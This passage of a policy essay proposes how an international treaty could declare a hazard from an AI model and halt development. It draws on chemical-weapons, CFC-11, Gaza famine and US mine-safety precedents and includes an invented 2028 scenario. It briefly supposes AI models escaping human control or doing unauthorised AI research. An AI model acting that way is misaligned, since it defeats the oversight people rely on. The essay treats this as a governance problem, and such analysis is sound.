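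The suspension did not make Syria give up its remaining weapons. That became possible only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities let investigators in. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that its staff and the Syrian authorities had found a cache Assad's government had never declared, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that by September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, in the first such work since 2014.

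Ending the penalty also required some flexibility. The 2021 decision suspended Syria's rights until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed a list of measures, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The OPCW's Executive Council restored those rights in July 2026, while Syria still had weapons to destroy. It cited a "change in circumstances", according to Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Making a cooperative new government wait until it had destroyed its predecessor's stockpile would have served little purpose.

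### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone high in the atmosphere, so governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to end production of such gases worldwide by 2010. Old foam and equipment still leak it, but those leaks should shrink each year.

Scientists detected a rise in CFC-11 emissions without visiting a factory. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, analysed air from remote measuring stations. The concentration of CFC-11 had fallen at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, but the fall then slowed by about half. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they calculated that annual emissions had increased from 54 ± 3 gigagrams (1 gigagram is 1,000 tonnes) in 2002–2012 to 67 ± 3 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 gigagrams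 a year, or about 25%.

They then looked for innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could explain some of the slowdown, and more detailed models suggested that the true increase might be as much as 50% smaller. But circulation could not explain all of it, because the concentration gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. Old foam was also unlikely, since it would have had to release its gas at twice the rate of 15 years earlier. The most plausible remaining explanation was unreported new production.

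The location was much less certain. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia. This suggested that the emissions came from that region, but the measurements could not identify a country, let alone a company.

The 2018 result falls between declaring a hazard and finding a violator. CFC-11 has no significant natural source, and every government had agreed to end production, so if the scientists were right about new production, somebody had broken the rules. The scientists had good evidence of both a hazard and a breach, but had not identified the violator.

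### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Measurements from stations closer to the source narrowed down its location. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and found that annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China were 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and made up at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

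They could not trace the rest. They found no significant increase in any other region with suitable data, but many parts of the world had no station close enough to detect one. *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that the agency's 2018 investigation in China found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam manufacturers.

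CFC-11 emissions soon fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that eastern China released 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2019, compared with about 7.2 gigagrams per year before the increase. Global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to 52 ± 10, close to their level before 2013. The decline came too early for the COVID-19 pandemic to explain it.

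The Chinese government began inspecting factories in late 2018, before the 2019 study identified eastern China as a major source. Stronger enforcement is therefore the most likely reason for much of the fall, although inspectors found little illegal production compared with the emissions scientists had measured. A finding with no named culprit seems to have been enough to start a response. But the 2018 paper had pointed to eastern Asia, and campaigners were already accusing Chinese companies, so Chinese officials had reason to expect that China would be named next.

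This is the best result of the four cases, but emissions had been high for about five years before the first paper appeared, and the new foam will leak gas for decades. By one estimate, illegal production had added 90 to 725 gigagrams to the world's store of CFC-11 by the start of 2020.

### How experts determine a famine

Famine experts have tried to base their findings on numbers instead of blame. Nineteen humanitarian organisations and regional bodies oversee the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which ranks hunger on a five-phase scale, according to Malay Mail (2025). If analysts find that at least one area is in famine, a committee of up to six independent experts reviews their conclusion.

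6abc's *Famine determined in parts of Gaza, 500,000 experiencing 'catastrophic' hunger* gives the three thresholds, and The Independent describes the third more exactly:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme shortage of food;
- at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people, or four children under five, out of every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

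Analysts prefer to measure malnutrition by comparing children's weight with their height. Where conditions prevent this, they measure the circumference of children's upper arms. The two methods identify different numbers of children as malnourished, so the arm measurement has its own threshold of 15%.

War often prevents analysts from measuring all three conditions. They can therefore classify an area as in "famine with reasonable evidence" if they have direct evidence that it has passed the thresholds for two conditions and can reasonably infer from other evidence that it has passed the third. FEWS NET (2025), an American famine-warning network, used this category for Gaza.

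### The Gaza determination of August 2025

On 22 August 2025 the IPC announced a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. More than half a million people across the Gaza Strip faced catastrophic hunger, and another 1.07 million were one phase below, according to the Food Security Cluster (2025), which coordinates food aid. The IPC expected the famine to spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis governorates by the end of September.

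Analysts had clear evidence that the area had passed the thresholds for food and malnutrition. Deaths were harder to count, so analysts inferred that it had passed that threshold too. PBS's *Experts warned that Gaza was at risk of famine* explains that Israel's severe limits on access made data difficult to gather. The review committee judged that conditions in North Gaza were similar or worse, but the IPC did not have enough data to classify that governorate. A lack of access can therefore prevent a hazard finding where it may be needed most.

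The same day, Israel's government denied that there was a famine and said that the IPC had relied on partial data, much of it from Hamas, and had ignored aid entering the territory. Israeli officials also accused the IPC of halving its malnutrition threshold to 15% to get the result it wanted, and said that recorded deaths from malnutrition were far below the third threshold. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the report a lie, and his government later demanded that the IPC withdraw it.

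The IPC replied that it had not changed its rules. Its manual already contained the lower threshold for arm measurements, and analysts had used that method in other crises. This answer is convincing, and the IPC could give it only because it had published the method in advance. The objection about deaths is stronger, since the experts had inferred, not measured, that deaths had reached the threshold. But official counts miss many deaths when hospitals have collapsed, and Israel was restricting the access that would have allowed a better count.

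A finding that assigns no legal blame can still draw political attack, and the Gaza finding was not wholly neutral. International IDEA's *Global hunger monitor declares state of famine in Gaza Governorate* (2025) reports that the review committee called the famine man-made and a result of the war. Middle East Eye's *Famine officially declared in Gaza by global hunger monitor* (2025) reports that the UN human rights chief went further, calling it a "direct result" of Israeli government policy. Since Israel controlled what entered the territory, people would have drawn conclusions about responsibility even if no official had commented.

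The same would happen with AI, because everyone would know which company had built the model that experts declared dangerous.

Fixed numbers helped the famine experts because critics had to dispute a threshold or a measurement, and outsiders could check whether the criticism was fair. If the experts had relied on a word such as "extraordinary", as the WHO does, they would have found it harder to show that they had followed their own rules.

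### What an early warning can achieve

A famine determination does not oblige anyone to act. By December 2025, after an October ceasefire had let in more food, the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine. It would be hard to tell how much the determination contributed to the ceasefire, given all the other pressure for one.

Earlier warnings had mixed results. In March 2024 the IPC warned that famine was "imminent" in Gaza. A temporary increase in aid between May and August brought some relief, according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* (2025). But aid then declined, and in March 2025 Israel imposed a blockade. The August 2025 determination followed five earlier IPC assessments.

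A warning that prompts people to act may prevent the event it predicted, and critics can then dismiss it as a false alarm. Experts who called for a halt to AI development would have the same problem. If the halt worked, nobody would see the disaster it prevented, but companies could calculate how much money they lost by stopping.

### Two ways to clear an American mine

Under section 107(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act, an American mine inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must decide which part of the mine it affects and order the operator to remove everyone from that area, without first having to persuade a government to act. Only people with specified duties, such as repairing the fault, may enter. The section, as reproduced on govinfo, does not require the inspector to find a violation. In this respect it resembles the EU AI Act's rule on systems that comply with the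 law but still present a risk.

Section 104(d) gives inspectors a separate power over operators who repeatedly break the rules. OpenJurist's *30 USC 814* sets out the process, which begins with a citation for a violation that could contribute significantly to a hazard and that resulted from the operator's "unwarrantable failure" to comply. An unwarrantable failure is aggravated conduct beyond ordinary negligence. An inspector who finds another one within 90 days orders people out of the affected area. The FMSHRC, the independent commission that reviews such orders, explains that similar violations then lead to further orders until an inspection finds none.

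| | Section 107(a) | Section 104(d) |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector must find | An imminent danger | A repeated unwarrantable failure to follow a safety standard |
| Does it require a violation? | No | Yes |
| Does it require an imminent danger? | Yes | No |
| What closes | The area where the danger exists | The area the violation affects |
| When people can return | When the danger and its causes are gone | When the operator has corrected the violation |
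| Effect on later inspections | None by itself | Similar violations bring further orders until a clean inspection |

An operator can ask the commission to review an imminent danger order within 30 days, but neither the commission nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime, according to PolicyRisk, so the area stays closed. Even an operator who turns out to be right loses days of production, which legislators evidently considered better than leaving miners in danger during an appeal.

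### Danger and fault in the same mine

An inspector at Utah Power & Light's Cottonwood Mine thought that drivers of certain diesel loading vehicles could see too little around them, and issued a section 107(a) order without charging any violation. The FMSHRC (1991) vacated the order. Section 107(a) lets inspectors act without finding fault, but the commission's case law requires the danger to be imminent, and a hazard that might injure somebody eventually is not enough.

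In a West Virginia case, an inspector issued both a danger order and a violation order over the same conveyor. Eastern Associated Coal had left a roller unguarded, and miners had cleaned up spilled material around it while the belt was moving. The company argued that it should not receive two orders for one condition. According to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEVA 89-192*, the commission disagreed because the danger order protected the miners at once, while the violation order preserved the consequences of the company's aggravated failure.

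The commission can also review an imminent-danger finding separately from an alleged violation. In a 2012 dispute with Mill Branch Coal, the FMSHRC judge had to decide whether the inspector had abused his discretion in finding an imminent danger and whether the company had violated safety standards. The abuse-of-discretion test gives inspectors some room for error because they have to decide on the spot, and punishing every mistaken order would encourage them to wait.

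American law defines an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. The developer in the opening example would probably argue that its model poses no such danger, since any serious harm would come through successors it has not yet built. But under this definition, imminence depends on how long the harm would take to prevent as well as how soon it would come. If each new model could help produce the next faster than anyone could check it, a treaty body might reasonably conclude that it had to act before the harm was close.

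### What would carry over to AI?

Three conditions helped people establish these dangers or respond to them, though no case outside the mines had all three. An unreleased AI model could lack all of them.

| Case | Could outsiders measure the danger? | Was harm already visible? | Could the body making the finding stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attacks in Syria | Partly, from samples and witnesses | Yes | No |
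| CFC-11 | Yes, from other countries | No, but the gas was measurable | No |
| Famine in Gaza | Partly, because Israel limited access | Yes | No |
| American mines | Yes, by entering the mine | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Unreleased AI model | Only if the developer gives access | Perhaps not | Only if a law or treaty gives it the power |

Independent measurement worked well for CFC-11 because the gas spread around the world, as radiation from Chernobyl spread to Sweden, anyone with a good instrument could sample it, and almost any new production was suspicious. Outsiders can see some signs of AI training, such as the size of a data centre or the electricity it uses, but heavy use of AI chips is normal. A data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one running a popular chatbot. To learn about a dangerous model before its release, an AI body would need evaluators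 or informants inside the developer.

Investigators in Syria and Gaza could start from visible harm. Witnesses could describe a gas attack, and doctors could measure a child's arm to check for malnutrition. Mine inspectors often act before anyone is hurt, but they know from many decades of accidents what can happen, such as when a moving roller catches a sleeve. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that does AI research by itself.

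Power over the site matters most for a halt. Mine inspectors have that power because they enforce a country's law on its own territory. The OPCW depended on Syria's consent, and the scientists who traced CFC-11 depended on China to close illegal factories. China had good reasons to close them because it had promised to end production and its manufacturers could make foam with other chemicals. A government would give up much more by halting its leading AI company.

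Mine operators can usually remove a danger and stay in business. Eastern Associated Coal could fit a guard to its conveyor and keep selling coal. Under a rule like Amodei's speed limit, an AI developer could also keep selling its model, but it could no longer use the model for AI research, which may be the use it values most.

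## Could a hazard declaration and a violation finding be combined, and who would decide?

A mine inspector can order an operator to clear a tunnel because the roof looks unsafe, even if the operator has broken no rule. If the operator then sends miners back in, the violation is easy to prove. An AI treaty could follow the same sequence. A hazard declaration would oblige every party to stop specified work, whoever had built the dangerous model. A violation finding would come later, and only against a party that kept working or refused to let inspectors check that it had stopped.

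### The two-stage design

Governments would negotiate most of the terms in advance. The treaty would list dangerous capabilities, the tests for each one, the score that counts as dangerous and the work that has to stop. A state that joined would therefore consent to a halt before anyone knew whose model would trigger it. The declaration would bind the parties without further negotiation.

In the opening example, experts would declare that an AI model can now do AI research on its own. The developer and its competitors would stop training more capable models, and nobody could use an existing model to design a successor. The companies could still sell their existing models and do safety research. The developer could report its result without admitting to a violation, though the halt would give it some reason to withhold it.

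Parts of this design already appear in a draft treaty and in EU law. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It comes closest, since its agency could pause training over worrisome capabilities and would deal with violations separately. The agency would also keep details of a declared training run confidential unless it decided that the run violated the treaty, in which case it would give every party enough information to judge for itself. The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk also start with the hazard.

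*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends "dormant" agreements that governments negotiate early and activate in a crisis. Crossing a "red line" agreed in advance would set off a prepared response. The paper's precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a family of gases used in refrigeration. The eventual agreement came faster because an American-led draft was ready years before other governments were willing to adopt it.

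Nobody has tried the full combination on AI, so it still needs testing, and a drill would be an easy way to start. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes that states build and test the means to detect and halt dangerous AI development quickly. Governments could, for example, ask every developer to stop training for an hour, then see how long it takes them to stop and whether inspectors can confirm it.

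### How much proof should a halt require?

Suppose that a needless halt costs C, that failing to halt a real danger costs L, and that p is the probability that the danger is real. A halt is wasted only if there was no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Carrying on has an expected cost of pL. Halting is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(C + L)

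If a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as a needless halt, the threshold for halting is a 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, chance of danger. Experts who were 98% sure that a model was safe should therefore still stop it.

Governments will disagree about both costs, and the threshold moves a long way when they do. The values below are only illustrations.

| A government's view | C | L | Halt if the probability exceeds |
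|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A halt would also cost the country its lead over a rival | 11 | 99 | 10% |
| The harm would be serious, but the world could recover | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| The country would lose its lead, and the world could recover | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| The harm could include human extinction | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |

If experts put the probability at 5%, a government that accepts the starting values should halt, and so should one that fears extinction. The other three should continue development, even though nobody disputes the experts' estimate. The choice of threshold is therefore political, and governments should make it when they write the treaty. The experts would then only have to judge whether the danger exceeded the threshold.

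Disagreement about the probability may matter less. Gan uses a 75% chance of catastrophe from full-speed development and also reports results for 25%. Both figures are above a threshold of 1% or 10%, so people who hold either view should agree to halt. They would disagree if the threshold were 50%. But Gan's figures describe a scenario for the whole transition to highly advanced AI, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability for one model, so drafters would probably choose a test score at which they think the danger is high enough to justify a halt.

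The formula is least useful to people who think the potential loss is almost unlimited. Their threshold is so close to zero that every new frontier model would exceed it, and governments could not use it to decide when to act. Scher and colleagues, who fear extinction, reasonably propose standing limits on training instead.

A longer halt also needs a higher threshold. If a 30-day halt does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 99, the threshold is 1%. At the same rate, a year-long halt does 12 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 12/111, or about 11%. The treaty could therefore allow a short halt on weak evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it. The formula assumes that a halt removes the danger. If it removed only half the danger, and did the same harm whether or not the danger was real, the 1% threshold would roughly double.

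### Why blame needs stronger proof

A mistaken violation finding could bring sanctions on an innocent state. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of building superintelligence might even have its data centres bombed. The innocent state would suffer nearly all of this harm, whereas everyone shares the burden of a general halt. It might also conclude that cooperating with inspectors had gained it nothing.

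The same formula gives a much higher threshold when the main concern is to avoid punishing the innocent. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful punishment is ten times as bad as a missed violation, the accuser must be more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure.

Waiting for strong evidence of a violation is safer once the accused party has stopped work. If it may still be training a dangerous model, delay could do great harm. The treaty body could respond to a suspicion with extra inspections and reserve sanctions for proven violations. The standard of proof would be high but often easy to meet, because the body would only need to show that a developer had kept training or that inspectors could not get in.

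An accused party should not be able to defend itself by arguing that the model was safe after all. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to ignore any declaration they thought they could later discredit. The treaty could let a party appeal the declaration but require it to stay halted during the appeal, as American mine operators must.

### Three developers and two states

In this invented scenario, Alder and Birch are AI developers in State A, and Cedar is a developer in State B. Both states have joined a treaty that requires a halt when a model can complete 50% of a set of AI research tasks unaided and experts put the chance of severe harm above 2%.

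| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Alder reports that its new model completed 54% of the tasks |
| 6–15 March | Evaluators from two other countries repeat the tests at Alder and get 51% and 57% |
| 17 March | An expert panel estimates the chance of severe harm at 6% and declares a hazard; a 60-day halt begins for all three developers |
| 24 March | Inspectors confirm that Alder and Birch have stopped; Cedar says it has too, but it keeps them out of one data centre, citing secret government work |
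| 31 March | Inspectors offer to check the site's chip records and electricity use without entering the secret area |
| 14 April | State B rejects the offer |
| 28 April | The treaty's council, with State B unable to vote, finds it in violation for blocking verification and suspends its imports of AI chips |
| 16 May | New tests raise the panel's estimate to 15%, and the council extends the halt by 60 days |
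| 9 June | State B accepts the inspectors' offer; the records show no forbidden training, and the council lifts the suspension |
| 15 July | Evaluators confirm that Alder can detect and stop unauthorised research by its model, as the treaty requires for a restart; the halt ends |

Nobody accuses Alder, even though its model caused the halt. Birch has to stop without having built anything dangerous. State B loses chip imports over a data centre that turns out to be harmless. This may seem unfair, but for 11 weeks nobody outside the country could have known the data centre was harmless.

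The panel declares the hazard two weeks after Alder's report, and the council finds a violation five weeks after Cedar's refusal. Both delays are much shorter than the year a follower needs to catch up with a halted leader in Gan's main example.

However, the scenario optimistically assumes that Alder reports its own result, evaluators get in within three days, and State B eventually gives way. If Alder had hidden the result, the treaty body might have learned of it only from an employee or a spy.

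### Who should decide?

Governments could give the decision to one official, an expert panel, a majority of member states or a body whose leading members have vetoes. Each arrangement would be harder to maintain if the United States or China were responsible for the AI model.

| Who decides | An American model | A Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| One official | Can act in days, but Washington could threaten to leave or stop paying | Can act in days, but Beijing could accuse the official of serving American interests |
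| Expert panel | Many of the best-informed experts may have worked for the companies under review | Foreign experts may depend on information from Chinese regulators |
| Majority vote | American allies and chip customers may side with Washington | China's trading partners may side with Beijing |
| Body with vetoes | The United States can block the declaration, so nobody has to stop | China can do the same |

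The WHO's Director-General has shown that one official can act quickly and even overrule expert advisers. Such an official's ability to stand up to a great power depends on who can dismiss them. Under the draft from If Anyone Builds It, removing the head requires a two-thirds majority of the council, which is ten votes if all 15 members take part, so the United States could not do it alone.

Experts are better placed than diplomats to judge a test result, but they need access to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese regulators require developers to register and test models, so China may already hold much of the relevant evidence on its own companies. A foreign panel could ask for those results, but it would then be relying on the state it was assessing, so it would need to repeat at least the most important tests itself.

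Under a majority vote, the leading country could face a halt it considered unreasonable, even if every government voted honestly. A country with no frontier AI companies loses little from a halt, so it might sensibly vote for one at a probability of 1%, when the United States or China would wait for 10%. Votes of the IAEA's Board suggest that governments would also consider alliances and current negotiations.

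A single government's veto can prevent a halt if a declaration needs approval before it takes effect, or prolong the halt indefinitely if the declaration stays in force until everyone agrees to lift it. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a compromise in which urgent changes to computing limits expire after 30 days. The council has 24 hours to seek consensus on keeping a change before a majority decides.

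That compromise could suit hazard declarations too. An expert panel would start a short halt, and governments would vote on any extension, when the halt becomes more burdensome and they have had time to study the evidence. Governments would also decide whether a state had violated the treaty, and the accused state would not vote. The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that let other countries outvote them, so they would probably demand a veto at least over long extensions.

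### Could an existing body do the job?

AI security institutes have some of the necessary expertise, but not the authority. The National University of Singapore describes their international network as developing shared approaches to measurement and evaluation. Chatham House says that their agreements with frontier companies give them access that other institutions lack, and recommends expanding their mandates to include formal roles in a crisis. Membership is another difficulty, because China is not among the seven places that *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists as having set up such institutes or similar bodies by early 2025.

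Inspectors inside companies could find evidence sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's leading laboratories. The inspectors could question employees, inspect hardware and read company messages, code and computing records, but not change anything. To verify a halt on AI research done by AI, they would first look at the jobs using the most computing power. Companies already keep most of these records, so the inspectors would not have to wait for new technology.

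Inspectors with that much access would also learn a rival's trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal them easily. That may be true, but a government could tolerate some leaks and still refuse to hand over everything. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the choice of inspectors affects both security and political support, and that countries must weigh these effects against their need for good evidence that others are complying. Evaluators from third countries might be easier to accept, but they would have less reason than a rival to inspect thoroughly.

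The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess existing research on non-military AI and publish an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it. Chatham House suggests the panel as one body that could review how well governments had tried to prevent a crisis. The panel's reports could help drafters choose which capabilities to list, but an annual report is far too slow for a hazard declaration, and the panel has no power to inspect a company or order a halt.

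### False alarms and rivals

A low threshold guarantees many false alarms. If experts ordered a halt every time they accurately put the danger at 5%, about 19 out of 20 halts would be needless. The formula might still justify all 20, but politicians would have to defend stopping profitable work in those 19 cases. States might then ignore later declarations, so each false alarm would do harm beyond the lost work.

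Better tests would prevent some mistakes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports Righetti's warning that a model can pass a test for a dangerous capability without being dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an untrained person make a weapon. Short halts would limit the damage from the remaining mistakes. Chatham House also proposes judicial limits and strict transparency for governments' emergency powers, which should make it harder for officials to conceal a weak case.

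A government might also use a declaration to hold back a leading rival. It would have to halt its own developers too, but it could keep installing chips and be in a stronger position when work resumed. Similarly, the leading company could report its own breakthrough just before the second-placed company caught up, because a general halt would preserve its lead.

Agreeing on the tests before anyone reaches the limit would make such tactics harder, since no government would know yet whom the limit would hurt. Evaluators could also test all the leading models on a fixed schedule, so that a rival could not choose when the tests happened. But someone would still have to update the tests as AI changed, and governments would dispute the revisions.

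### How would a halt end?

Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental arrangements, including the NPT and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified the conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had succeeded. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI by how accurately they track the danger, how much freedom they leave to states, how easily parties can verify them, and how well similar conditions have worked before.

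| Condition | Accuracy | Freedom for states | Ease of verification | Past record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Countries set up a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A set period runs out | Low | Medium | High | High |
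| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Leave the conditions until later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness includes both AI safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. It is the only condition that scores high for accuracy, which Finke considers the most important quality, but experts would find it hard to say when the world was prepared enough. Other conditions are easier to manipulate. Companies could use a fixed time limit to get ready to race again, and someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could deliberately cause AI incidents.

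Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the agreement's limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the member states would then have to accept them. If the states could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This prevents one government from keeping the limits in place forever, but a government that wanted to race could reject every condition and wait for the agreement to expire.

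Finke designed this plan for a cap on computing power, under which AI could still improve. A complete five-year halt would cost much more and might not last. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation fails within two years. Short halts, like the 120-day one in the scenario, avoid most of this problem.

States could also try to escape a halt by leaving the treaty. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. That would be long enough here, because even if State B had given notice on the day of the declaration, the halt would have ended two days before its withdrawal took effect. If the halt were longer, State B could leave before it ended.

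### If the United States or China refuses

The most serious objection is that neither country may accept such a treaty. When the two governments agreed on talks and an incident channel in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI.

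The United States and China have made only modest commitments. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work.

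Political opinion could change quickly after a disaster, so there is a case for drafting a treaty before governments want one. Such preparation already has some support. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to back work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their message. NUS suggests that an international agency could start with a coalition of willing states, because waiting for unanimity would mean "paralysis".

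A coalition without one of the two leading powers could share tests and train inspectors, but a halt by its members could backfire. Gan finds that when a rival keeps racing, some safety rules reduce the risk from the leader's own AI but increase the risk to the world. In the main example, a cap on monthly risk does this because it slows the leader late in the race, when the rival can catch up by building very capable but less safe systems.

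A country that joined and then refused inspections would be almost as hard to handle. AI Frontiers suggests that a country denied access could slow its rival through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Threatening these measures might persuade a government to admit inspectors, but carrying them out could start a wider conflict. The treaty could instead release the other parties from the halt if a major power blocked verification for, say, 90 days. Governments would be more willing to stop if they knew they would not have to wait while a rival advanced, but using the clause would restart the race.

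The two countries could start smaller, with the incident channel. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. The countries could agree on one test, such as whether a model can do AI research unaided, and promise to tell each other when a model passes it. Neither would have to halt, but they would find out whether they can agree on what the result means.
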